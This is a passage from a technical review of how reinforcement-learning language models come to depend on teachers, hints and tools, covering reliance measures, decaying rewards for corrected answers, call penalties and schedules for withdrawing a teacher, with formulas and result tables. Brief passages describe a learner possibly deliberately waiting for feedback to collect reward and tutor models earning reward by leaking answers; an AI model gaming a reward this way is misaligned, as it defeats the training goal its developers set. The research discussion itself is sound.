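Even cheap help is not worth using if the learner cannot work without it afterwards. Researchers call this dependence, and they use the word for three different problems. A learner may solve a task only when a hint is in its prompt. It may habitually ask for help with tasks it can already do. Or it may imitate the teacher so closely that it stays near the teacher's level. Whether this last problem occurs depends mostly on when the teacher's influence ends.

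Needing hints and asking for them out of habit are different problems and are measured differently. Comparing a learner's performance with and without hints shows how much it needs them. A learner that solves 70% of tasks with hints and 20% without them needs the hints, even if it never asks for one. Habitual asking can be measured by counting calls on tasks the learner can solve alone. If a learner solves 90% of tasks alone but calls the teacher on all of them, most of the calls are a needless expense, and taking the teacher away would do little harm.

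### Measuring how much a solution owes to the hint

Xia and colleagues look for the need for hints during training, before any test without them. Their method, Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (HiLL), compares two probabilities for each correct rollout that the learner wrote with a hint in view:

reliance = log π(rollout | task and hint) − log π(rollout | task alone).

Here π is the probability that the learner's current weights give to the whole text. If the hint makes a solution 20 times as likely, the reliance is log 20, or about 3. Reliance should be low for a hint that suggests factoring an expression, which the learner might have thought of unprompted, and high for a hint that writes out the factors, because that supplies the decisive step.

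The average reliance of the correct rollouts sets a lower limit on how often the learner succeeds without the hint. Let p_h be its success rate with the hint and p its success rate without. The probability of any particular correct rollout is the success rate multiplied by that rollout's share of all successes. The log-ratio above therefore splits into two parts, and averaging over the correct hinted rollouts gives

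reliance = log(p_h / p) + KL,

where KL measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. KL is never negative, so reliance is at least log(p_h / p), which rearranges to

p ≥ p_h · exp(−reliance).

If the hinted success rate is 0.5, a reliance of 0.7 guarantees an unaided success rate of at least about 0.25, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only about 0.003.

The guaranteed success rate can be far below the true one. Suppose the learner solves a task half the time with or without the hint, but with the hint it switches to a method that accounts for only a tenth of its unaided successes. The reliance is then log 10, or about 2.3, and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 0.05 when the true rate is 0.5.

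### Why the guarantee is weakest where help matters most

If a learner succeeds 0.1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, its reliance is at least log 500, or about 6.2, however well the teacher words the hint. The tasks that most need help therefore always score badly on this measure.

HiLL writes hints only after all eight of the learner's rollouts on a task have failed. If a hint guarantees an unaided success rate of 0.25, the learner could already solve the task a quarter of the time without help, and would fail all eight rollouts on only 10% of its visits. The hints with the best guarantees would therefore tend to be for tasks on which the learner had merely been unlucky.

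The bound also describes only the learner before the update, because both probabilities come from the same weights. The proof therefore doesn't show how much training on the hinted solution will improve the learner. This matters particularly in HiLL, which keeps the hint in the prompt during the update, whereas Beacon deletes it. Any improvement HiLL produces without the hint has to come from generalization.

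In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the number of tokens in the rollout, so that long solutions do not score badly just for being long. The guarantee no longer holds after this division, but hints for hard tasks can still score well. The hint's score includes a transfer weight of exp(−reliance per token / 0.3). A reliance of 6.2 over 500 tokens is 0.012 per token, which gives a weight of 0.96. Without the division, the weight would be practically zero.

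The weight falls to one half only when a 500-token solution has a total reliance of about 104, far above the range where the bound guarantees anything useful. A hint has to change much of the learner's text to be penalized that heavily. Xia and colleagues found that even a phrase introducing the hint in the prompt increased reliance, because the learner then wrote things like "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write otherwise. A hint that gives away a short answer may change only a few tokens. If it raises the probability of the answer from 0.01 to 0.9, it adds 4.5 to the total, and the weight of a 500-token solution barely changes.

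*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) contains an earlier version of the idea that avoids some of this dilution. Its reward favors explanations that help a student find the solution and that remain plausible to a student who has seen only the question. The plausibility term uses the largest gap at any token as well as the average, so a single unexplained leap still counts in a long explanation.

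### What HiLL gained from penalizing reliance

HiLL's hint writer is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that trains alongside the learner and has the reference solution in its prompt. It is not a stronger teacher in the usual sense. Of the two learners, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is larger than the hint writer and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is slightly smaller. The knowledge the learner lacks comes from the reference solution, and the hint writer controls how much of it reaches the learner.

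For each task the learner has failed eight times, training proceeds as follows:

1. The hint writer reads the task, one failed rollout and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
2. The learner makes eight new attempts with each hint.
3. Each valid hint scores the chance of a mixed group at its success rate, multiplied by the transfer weight. A hint that breaks the format or gives away the answer scores −0.2.
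4. The rollouts from the best hint replace the failed group in the learner's update, provided that the score is above zero.
5. GRPO updates the hint writer by comparing the scores of the four hints.

The table gives average unaided accuracy. The version without the transfer weight rewards a hint only for producing a mixed group. In the self-hinting method, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, the learner writes its own hints from the reference solution.

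| Training | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, other subjects | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-hinting | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without transfer weight | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

In mathematics, the transfer weight accounts for a third of HiLL's gain over GRPO with the Llama learner and about half with the Qwen learner. Reliance rose steadily during training without the weight but stayed low with it. Xia and colleagues also tried three penalty strengths with the Llama learner, and all three beat the version without a penalty. A stronger penalty lowered reliance but left more groups without a success, because the hints became too vague to help.

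These differences are one or two points, and Xia and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. They took the GRPO and self-hinting results from the earlier paper, so the comparison between the two versions of HiLL is the most direct. HiLL's steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's with the Llama learner and 2.6 times as long with the Qwen learner. Given HiLL's computing time, GRPO could have trained for more steps or used larger groups.

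The penalty also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For one geometry problem, the hint produced with the penalty was 18 words long and suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The hint produced without the penalty used 108 words to define the coordinates and set up the equations. The learner solved the problem in one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one.

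A second example is less reassuring because the short hint nearly gives away the answer. The task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint refers to a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 and gives the result as "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25. Xia and colleagues present the hint as conceptual guidance, but neither the rule against leaks nor the transfer weight stopped it from coming this close to the answer.

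A developer who uses a commercial teacher cannot train it to write better hints, but could still request several and keep the one with the best score, since measuring reliance requires only the learner's own probabilities. HiLL's experiments do not show how much of the gain would remain, because HiLL uses the penalty both to select hints and to train the model that writes them.

### Paying less for a corrected answer

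Xia and colleagues discourage dependence by choosing better hints. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the learner's reward for succeeding with help. The learner, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answers multiple-choice science questions. If its first answer is wrong, a teacher reads the attempt, points out the main mistake and suggests a next step. The learner then sees this feedback and answers again. The teacher is either another copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct or the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B, and it only has to return text.

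A correct first answer receives a reward of 1. A correct second answer receives the share of first answers in the batch that were correct, so its reward is 0.4 if the learner solved 40% of the batch on the first attempt. Wrong answers receive 0. The general rule allows more attempts and gives each correct later answer the average reward of all earlier attempts, but the experiments used at most two attempts.

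The effect is larger than the difference between 1 and 0.4 suggests, because the learner trains on how far each reward lies above or below the batch average. Suppose the learner gets 40 of 100 first answers right, and feedback corrects 54 of the other 60:

| Reward for a corrected answer | Average reward over all 160 answers | Correct first answer, above average by | Corrected answer, above average by |
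|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 (fixed) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 (SocraticPO) | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.015 |

With full reward, more than half of the successes that training reinforces are answers written after feedback. Under SocraticPO's rule, those answers get almost no reinforcement when the teacher can correct nearly everything. If the teacher corrected only half of the 60, a corrected answer would score 0.075 above the average, so the learner still gets some credit for using feedback when only some attempts benefit from it.

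Liu and colleagues tested the rule on four sciences. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-4B as teacher | Qwen3.5-27B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward for corrected answers | 0.7188 | 0.7057 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 0.7406 | 0.7259 |
| SocraticPO's decaying reward | 0.7498 | 0.7624 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and no teacher reached 0.7388. The learner therefore did worse with the stronger teacher than with none when corrected answers earned full reward, and still did worse when their reward was reduced by a fixed discount. The learner benefited more from the stronger teacher than from the weaker one only when the reward decayed. With full reward, the learner's answers after feedback improved faster early in training, but its unaided answers ended up worse.

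The learner may come to depend on help because too much of its training goes into answering with feedback in view, which never happens when it works alone. This would also explain why the stronger teacher did more damage, since it presumably corrected more answers. Liu and colleagues instead explain that the learner can exploit the teacher by waiting for help and still collecting the full reward. This seems less likely because their update rule gives a wrong first answer no credit for a later correction, so the learner has little reason to fail deliberately.

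The test sets are small, with 210 questions in chemistry, 94 in materials science, 80 in physics and 50 in biology. With the stronger teacher, removing the decay lowered accuracy in biology by 11 points, but that is only about five questions. The seven-point drop in chemistry is better evidence. The overall drop is 5.7 points whether subjects or questions are weighted equally.

A second attempt also improves the odds of a correct answer without any teaching, because once the learner knows that one of four options is wrong, a blind guess succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter. Liu and colleagues tested a version that replaced the feedback with a fixed request to try again. It averaged 0.7064, below ordinary reinforcement learning, so the gain did not come from the extra attempt.

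If the learner were simply becoming more like its teacher, the two models' token probabilities should have grown closer during training. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher on the materials questions, the difference did not consistently shrink, although the learner's accuracy improved. This is evidence against plain imitation, but it comes from one subject and a teacher that does not appear in the main results. A learner could also come to need feedback without imitating the model that provides it.

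RelayLLM applies the same principle by rewarding independent successes more than assisted ones. In EAPO, Song and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and make the teacher's replies scarcer. SocraticPO's rule has the practical advantage of needing no schedule, because the reward depends on the learner's own success rate. The reward rises as the learner improves, but the learner then has fewer wrong first answers to correct.

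### When the teacher gives the answer away

In most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, showing the teacher the correct answer made the learner less accurate, even though knowing the answer should help the teacher find the learner's mistake. They suggest that the teacher may reveal parts of the solution even when its instructions forbid this, or may work backwards from the answer instead of diagnosing the learner's reasoning. Access to the answer did help in chemistry when a Qwen3-8B model served as its own teacher.

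Obvious leaks seem to be uncommon. In an audit reported in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply. With Gemma 4 26B as the student, the judge found leaks in at most 5% of replies for every teacher tested. The rate was consistently lowest when the teacher had neither the answer nor a solution. But the judge looked for information that made the problem trivial, so it would not have flagged a hint just because the teacher had worked backwards from the answer to write it.

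Training on reasoning that works backwards from a known answer can do harm by itself. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students trained on reasoning written by a model that could see the answer with students trained on reasoning written by a model that could not. On MATH-500, the first group stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 48.7% of solutions, compared with 36.5% for the second group. They were also less accurate, by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 21.1 points for Qwen3-4B on problems where both students gave an answer. The Qwen3-4B student in the first group also failed to produce an answer within the length limit on 12.6% of problems, compared with 1.8% for its counterpart. These students learned to copy whole solutions, so the harm from a short hint is probably smaller.

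Leaks also make it harder to choose which help to train on. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) give a model extra information, then train the same model without that information to match the token probabilities it produces with it. The information is either successful attempts by two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, or hints based on those attempts. A natural way to choose among 16 versions of the information would be to pick the one that most improves the informed model's success.

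This worked on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, where the correlation with results after training was between 0.81 and 0.96 for three learners. On the household tasks in ALFWorld it was 0.46, −0.10 and −0.56, so for two of the learners more helpful information tended to lead to worse results after training. Zou and colleagues found that the informed model could copy the final action from a successful attempt without carrying out the steps before it. In a set of customer-service tasks, it could read the answer from the extra information without making the required changes to the database. Its success therefore showed that the information helped with the task, but not that it was useful for training.

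One proposed check is whether the information lowers the probability of what the learner wrote more at its mistakes than at comparable steps in other attempts at the same task. Across all nine combinations of learner and benchmark, this measure's correlation with the results after training ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The check requires a judge to locate the mistakes.

A larger overall change in the model's probabilities also went with better training in eight of the nine combinations. In HiLL, Xia and colleagues found that less reliance was better, but they scored text the learner wrote with help, where a large change means that the learner would probably not have written it alone. Zou and colleagues scored text the learner wrote without help, where a large change means that the extra information has something to correct.

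Rewarding the tutor for what the student learns does not fully solve the problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors of 4 to 27 billion parameters on a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In these experiments, tutors could still gain reward by handing out answers, even though the student was tested on a new problem, so the method needed separate rules to block such replies.

### Asking out of habit

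The clearest measurements of needless asking come from models that call a Python interpreter instead of a stronger model. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) first had models answer each mathematics question 1,024 times without the tool to measure how often they could solve it alone. When given the tool, Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls per question on those it nearly always solved alone, and it often made no call on questions it almost never solved alone.

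Training on correctness alone made the overuse of tools worse. A 7B Qwen model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool use per problem on hard competition problems. The trained models made more calls than the estimated maximum that a correct solution needs, so learning to use the tool well probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Zeng and colleagues then subtracted 0.05 from the reward of a correct answer for each call. With at most 16 calls, a correct answer still earned at least 0.2, while a wrong one earned −1, so the model never gained by giving up a correct answer to avoid calls. Averaged over three test sets, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem. Zeng and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained, which is roughly right. The 7B model's average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, mostly because its AIME 2024 score dropped from 40.0% to 35.8%. A 32B model scored slightly higher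 with the penalty than without it.

Unnecessary calls may also lower accuracy. On grade-school problems that the models usually solved alone, access to the tool reduced average accuracy by 3 to 14 points, depending on the group of models. Part of this drop may be a selection effect, since the study sorted problems by the models' scores without the tool, and some of those scores would have been lucky. But the drop reached 49 points for one small Llama model, which is too much for luck to explain.

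Stating a penalty for calls in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for applying one in training. When You and colleagues introduced a small penalty for consulting an expert, four of their seven models asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. The models could read the numbers but had trouble using them. In a purely numerical task that gave them the accuracies and penalties, they chose the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Stating the expected score of both options raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. In question answering, however, a table of those scores usually made the models' own answers less accurate.

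A uniform penalty also discourages useful calls, so some methods try to penalize only unnecessary ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a small judge model, GPT-5 Nano, decide whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, and subtracts reward only if the judge decides that it could. This standard does not fit a weak learner well, because a small model may need help that a competent model would not.

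Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure the need for tools from the learner's own results. Their method is also called EAPO but is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method. It includes attempts without tools in every group of rollouts and penalizes redundant calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with GRPO, it reduced calls by 18% to 25% across three learners and improved their average performance by 7% to 10%.

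A learner's reliance on help does not always grow. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner can consult a textbook but may stop doing so as it gets better at solving problems alone. The method therefore adds a bonus for correct solutions that used the book, and reduces the bonus over time but never to zero. Penalizing calls would be the wrong choice for such a learner, so a developer has to measure how often a learner calls for help on tasks it can already solve before deciding whether to discourage or encourage calls.

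## When and how the teacher is withdrawn

Penalties and decaying rewards make help less valuable to the learner but leave the teacher in place. A training system can also end the teacher's influence partway through the run. In several studies from 2026, this produced a better learner than keeping the teacher to the end, even when the teacher had clearly sped up early training. The studies differ on how to choose when to withdraw the teacher.

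### Why help can start to hurt

Most of these studies add on-policy distillation to GRPO, so each update has two aims, a higher reward and a closer match to the teacher. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, worked out when these aims conflict. Let g be the change in the weights that raises the expected reward fastest, and h the change that increases the mismatch with the teacher fastest. The combined update moves the weights along g − λh, where λ is the weight on distillation. For a small step of size η, the expected reward changes by about

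η(‖g‖² − λ⟨g, h⟩).

The inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is negative when moving towards the teacher also raises the reward, and positive when it lowers the reward. Suppose ‖g‖² is 1. If λ⟨g, h⟩ is −0.5 early in training, the combined update gains 1.5, compared with 1 for GRPO alone. If λ⟨g, h⟩ later becomes 0.5, the distillation term reduces the gain to 0.5. In one ALFWorld household task, the learner correctly headed for the microwave, but the teacher gave that action a low probability, so distillation discouraged a move that the reward reinforced.

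A learner that matched its teacher perfectly would succeed exactly as often as the teacher, so distillation should help a learner that is weaker than its teacher and hold back one that is stronger. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, tested this with eight checkpoints of a 3B learner from different stages of training on ALFWorld. They trained each checkpoint for 15 more updates, once with GRPO alone and once with GRPO plus distillation from a 1.5B teacher. The table shows five of the eight checkpoints.

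| Teacher's lead over the learner at the start | Effect of adding distillation |
|---|---|
| 41.3 points | +14.1 points |
| 19.0 | +5.2 |
| 9.6 | +2.2 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 |
| −9.9 | −20.8 |

The effect shrank steadily as the teacher's lead narrowed across all eight checkpoints, and it turned negative once the learner was ahead. These results come from one teacher on one benchmark, but the harm at the bottom of the table is larger than the benefit at the top.

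### Fixed schedules

The simplest rule reduces the weight on the teacher in a straight line and removes it at step N:

λ_t = λ₀ × max(1 − t/N, 0).

EAPO's 1/s schedule for the teacher's replies is also fixed in advance, though it never quite reaches zero.

*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the linear schedule with a 7B learner and a larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each position in the learner's rollout, the update raises the learner's probability of producing the token the teacher would write next. On six mathematics benchmarks, the learner averaged 43.4% without a teacher, 44.1% with a constant weight on the teacher, and 45.6% when the weight fell linearly to zero by step 200. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from phasing the teacher out. Extending the decline to the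 last step of the run gave a lower training reward than ending it at step 200, so a period of training on the reward alone seems useful.

It is unclear whether this learner had caught up with its teacher, because the teacher averaged 68.6% when it could write at length but 46.0% when limited to 8,192 tokens.

Other fixed schedules have had mixed results. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), mixing correct teacher answers into the rollouts, mainly early in training, changed the total score by −0.24 points for a 9B learner, +1.11 for a 4B learner and +0.30 for a 2B learner. *CanvasAnneal* (2026) hides more of the teacher's solution as training proceeds. It is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden text instead of writing from left to right. It improved results on MATH500 and on Countdown, a number puzzle, but not on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

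### Withdrawing the teacher when the learner catches up

Huang and colleagues' method, Gap-Adaptive Teacher Scheduling (GATS), ties the weight to the learner's progress:

λ_t = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0).

M_S is the learner's average success rate on training tasks over the previous five updates, and M_T is the teacher's average over the last five updates of its own training. If M_T is 0.74, the weight is 0.73 when M_S is 0.20 and 0.19 when M_S is 0.60. Once M_S reaches M_T, the system removes the teacher permanently and continues with GRPO.

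The teachers in these experiments were smaller than the learners, but they had already trained on the same tasks with GRPO. The table shows average success on five test sets from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld after 150 updates.

| Teacher and learner | Teacher itself | Learner, no teacher | Learner, permanent teacher | Learner, GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 40.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 64.8% |
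| 1.5B and 14B | 40.9% | 61.9% | 40.9% | 66.3% |
| 3B and 7B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 64.7% |

With a permanent teacher, the learner ended within two points of the teacher's level in all three cases, even where it would have done 21 points better alone. With GATS, which makes the teacher's influence temporary, the 7B learner did equally well with the weaker and the stronger teacher.

Success during training shows what happened before and after the teacher was withdrawn. The next table covers the 3B teacher and the 7B learner. Every method gets the GPU hours that 150 updates of plain GRPO take, including any hours spent training and running the teacher.

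| Environment | No teacher | Permanent teacher | GATS at withdrawal | GATS at the end of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71.9% | 73.6% | about 74% | 84.9% |
| WebShop | 64.0% | 58.8% | about 59% | 77.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.8% | 39.7% | about 33% | 46.0% |

The learner gained 11 to 18 points after the teacher was withdrawn. On test tasks of the kinds used in training, it reached 76.8% on ALFWorld, 78.4% on WebShop and 50.5% on ScienceWorld. When trained without a teacher, it reached 63.0%, 61.2% and 38.0%, and when trained with a teacher throughout, it reached 69.8%, 57.6% and 32.8%.

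The evidence that the weight has to follow the gap is weaker. With the 1.5B teacher and the 7B learner, GATS averaged 69.7% on three test sets, and a linear schedule ending at step 20 averaged 68.3%. Each average covers 1,152 test episodes, so sampling error alone could explain the difference. Linear schedules ending at steps 40, 60 and 80 scored between 59.6% and 63.5%. The practical advantage of GATS is that it doesn't require searching for a good stopping point. Huang and colleagues evaluated each trained learner three times but do not report repeated training runs, so some of the variation between schedules may be chance.

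The rule suits a teacher that the learner can overtake. If a much stronger model solves 95% of the tasks and the learner levels off at 70%, the weight never falls below 0.26, so the teacher is never fully withdrawn.

### Retiring the teacher when imitation stalls

Yu and colleagues' method, RetireOPD, also watches whether the learner is still becoming more like the teacher. The teacher starts as a copy of the learner. It trains with GRPO while it has written advice about the tasks in its prompt, and the learner never sees this advice. Every five steps, the system carries out the following checks:

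1. It computes D, the average of log π_learner − log π_teacher over the tokens the learner wrote in those steps.
2. It measures S, the learner's success rate on a set of validation tasks.
3. It retires the teacher permanently if (D_now − D_before)/D_now ≥ 0 and (S_now + S_before)/(2 S_teacher) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose D falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The first ratio is −0.2, so the teacher stays. If D next rises to 0.26, the ratio is 0.04 and the learner has stopped moving closer to the teacher. If the teacher solves 80% of the validation tasks and the learner's last two scores are 70% and 76%, the second ratio is 0.91, and the system retires the teacher. The first condition is used because distillation keeps pushing D down. If D stops falling, either the reward is pushing it up or distillation has little left to add. The second condition prevents a random fluctuation from ending the help too early.

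With a 3B learner on ALFWorld, the rule withdrew the teacher at step 60 and the learner reached 93.8%, compared with 82.8% with a permanent teacher and 75.0% with none. Other thresholds withdrew the teacher between steps 55 and 95, and the learner reached 89.1% to 91.4%. The gap between 89.1% and 93.8% is only six of the 128 validation tasks, so the exact step seems to matter much less than withdrawing the teacher at all. Bringing the teacher back at step 90 did not help.

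Retiring the teacher also made the most difference in this setting. In the other five combinations of learner size and benchmark, it added 2.3 to 5.9 points compared with keeping the teacher throughout training.

Keeping the teacher permanently harmed the learner far less in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. In all six combinations, the learner that kept its teacher beat both plain GRPO and the teacher itself. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues gave distillation a weight of 0.01, while Huang and colleagues' permanent-teacher runs used a weight of 1. When Yu and colleagues raised the weight to 0.1, the learner improved faster at first but finished lower. A learner with a permanent teacher can thus barely surpass the teacher's level when distillation has a large weight, but is held back only slightly when the weight is small.

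### Keeping only the answers the learner cannot beat

A system can also withdraw the teacher one task at a time. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, trained an 8B learner on medical questions, with one answer per question that a commercial model such as GPT-5 Chat had written in advance. The learner writes eight answers of its own, and the system scores all nine. It keeps the teacher's answer only if

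R(teacher's answer) > max R(learner's answers),

in which case the answer replaces one of the learner's rollouts, chosen at random. If the teacher's answer scores 0.60 and the learner's best scores 0.55, the teacher's answer stays. Once the learner's best answer scores 0.60, the system drops it.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, this rule is equivalent to the failure trigger with an added check on the teacher. It keeps the teacher's answer only if that answer is correct and all eight rollouts fail. When the teacher's answer is correct, the rule keeps it on 66% of visits to a question the learner solves 5% of the time, but on only 6% of visits to one it solves 30% of the time.

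The table gives scores on HealthBench, where a judge model checks open-ended medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Model or training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The teacher, GPT-5 Chat | 51.9 |
| Learner, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 59.8 |
| Learner, teacher's answers kept throughout | 52.7 |
| Learner, supervised training on the answers, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 |
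| Learner, teacher's answers dropped once matched | 65.4 |

As with GATS, keeping the teacher throughout training left the learner near the teacher's level and below what it could reach alone. Part of this shortfall may come from another component of the method, which strengthens the update on teacher tokens to which the learner assigns low probability. In a separate comparison with ordinary updates and a learner already familiar with the teacher's style, keeping every teacher answer still made performance plateau earlier. So did looser rules that kept answers beating only the learner's average or worst rollout.

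Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning withdraws the teacher once, at a set time, and it scored within two points of the full method. The choice of teacher again made little difference. The learner scored 67.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 66.0 with the much weaker Qwen3-8B.

Because the teacher wrote its answers before training began, dropping them saves no calls. A rule from robotics reduces the calls themselves. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, train a small controller with occasional suggestions from a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The number of calls per rollout is

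max(N_min, N_max × exp(−κ Δr)),

rounded to a whole number, where Δr is the recent gain in average reward and κ sets how fast the calls decline. With N_max = 20 and κ = 1, the controller would make about seven calls at a gain of 1 and about one at a gain of 3. Once the reward has been rising steadily and the gain passes 3, the calls stop permanently. Moroncelli and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing that training runs which were still stuck hovered around 2, so other tasks would need a different value.

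### Four continuations of the same run

Comparisons between whole training runs mix the effect of withdrawing the teacher with the effects of earlier differences between the runs. *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to RelayLLM, avoided this by branching four runs from a single checkpoint at step 200. The learner, Qwen3-1.7B, answered medical questions. Its teacher was a frozen copy of the same model from before training, with the scoring criteria for each question in its prompt, so the experiment tests withdrawal but not the use of a stronger model. The table gives the gain in validation score, in points, over the level just before the split.

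| What happened to the teacher at step 200 | Steps 270–300 | Steps 310–350 | Steps 360–390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.14 | 4.71 | 5.06 |
| Weakened to 30% of its weight | 3.45 | 3.73 | 4.11 |
| Replaced by a copy of the current learner | 3.22 | 3.55 | 3.76 |
| Kept unchanged | 2.49 | 2.67 | 2.88 |

For the first 60 steps after the split, the four runs stayed within 0.8 points, and the run with the weakened teacher briefly led. After that, the run with the teacher removed led throughout, so a test that stopped soon after the withdrawal would have missed the benefit. Each branch is a single run, so the order of the two middle rows could easily change, but the gap between removing and keeping the teacher grew in every period.

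The third row is relevant to a possible alternative to withdrawal, which is renewing the teacher. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) describes a system that builds the teacher from a copy of the learner and renews it whenever the learner has nearly matched it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a single renewal was better than keeping the old teacher but worse than having no teacher.

In normal use, RELAY removes the teacher when the distillation loss stops falling. It compares the average loss m over the latest 20 steps with the average over the 20 before, and acts when

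(m_before − m_now)/m_before < 0.05

holds for five comparisons in a row. A fall from 0.200 to 0.192, for instance, is only 4% and counts towards the five. On the medical questions, the rule removed the teacher at step 171. GPT-5.1, as an independent judge, scored the resulting learner at 46.8, compared with 46.4 for removal at step 200, 45.8 at step 140, 44.2 for a permanent teacher and 42.2 for GRPO alone. Zheng and colleagues had tuned the rule on this same combination of model and subject, so its small lead over the fixed removal times is weak evidence. They then reused the settings for three other combinations, where the rule acted between steps 122 and 159 and the learner beat plain GRPO each time.

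RELAY's teacher stopped being useful long before the learner caught up with it. At step 140, the teacher scored 90.5 when given the criteria, while the learner scored 40.4. GATS's formula would have kept the teacher at a weight of 0.55, and RetireOPD's second condition would not have been met. The updates from GRPO and from distillation were also close to perpendicular, so distillation was mostly moving the learner in a direction unrelated to the reward. A learner can therefore stop benefiting from a particular kind of help while the teacher is still far ahead, and this is likely with a much stronger external model. That favours rules that track how much the help is adding over rules that wait for the learner to match the teacher.

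Loss of variety in the learner's output does not explain all these results. Yu and colleagues found that a permanent teacher made the learner's token choices more predictable, whereas in RELAY one kept them less predictable than they were after the teacher was removed. The two methods use opposite directions of KL divergence, which may account for the difference.

### Fresh hints or a stronger author?

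Hints raise the same problem as distillation. In *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the learner writes its own hints from a reference solution whenever all its rollouts on a task fail. The updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly perpendicular, so progress with hints did not ensure progress without them. Using several hints per task sped up early learning, but accuracy later declined.

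Their method reduces the weight on hinted attempts as ordinary attempts become informative. If f is the share of groups in which every unaided rollout fails and m the share with mixed results, both smoothed over time, the weight is

β = κ × (f/(f + m))^γ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, with γ = 5. With κ = 1, the weight is 0.24 when 60% of groups fail and 20% are mixed. It drops to 0.004 when 20% fail and 40% are mixed. The rule needs no measurement of the teacher, which makes it easy to apply to help from a commercial model.

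The table gives the unaided accuracy of Qwen3-8B, averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.58% |
| Fixed | 44.96% |
| Linear decline | 48.25% |
| Exponential decline in stages | 51.25% |
| Set by the share of failed groups | 53.76% |

Permanent hints gave worse results than no hints, and the data-driven weight did better than both fixed schedules. It is unclear how well those schedules were tuned, and Huang and colleagues' search shows that choosing the end point well can remove most of such a difference.

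*Teach to Learn* also compares sources of hints. Accuracy was 48.80% with hints that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote before training and 50.16% with hints that the learner wrote as it trained. These conditions differ in both the author and the time of writing, so this comparison alone does not show that the learner writes better hints than the larger model. In a third condition, the original Qwen3-8B wrote all the hints before training, and accuracy was 48.07%. Among hints written in advance, those from the larger model therefore gave 0.7 points higher accuracy, which is within the variation between runs. With the 8B model as author, writing the hints during training instead of beforehand raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Training the learner to write better hints added another 3.6 points, producing the full result of 53.76%.

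Using fresh hints therefore seems to matter more than which model writes them, but the experiment did not have the 30B model write new hints throughout training, which would settle the question. The larger model also had little chance to show an advantage. Every hint writer had a reference solution, so none had to solve the problem, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. It is also unclear why fresh hints work better. The hint writer does not see the learner's failed attempts, so the benefit can't come from correcting specific mistakes. It may come from the learner's growing ability to explain a solution, or from seeing a new hint each time a task is repeated. If variety is the reason, a developer could buy several hints per task from a strong model in one batch instead of calling it throughout the run.

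### Speed without a higher final level

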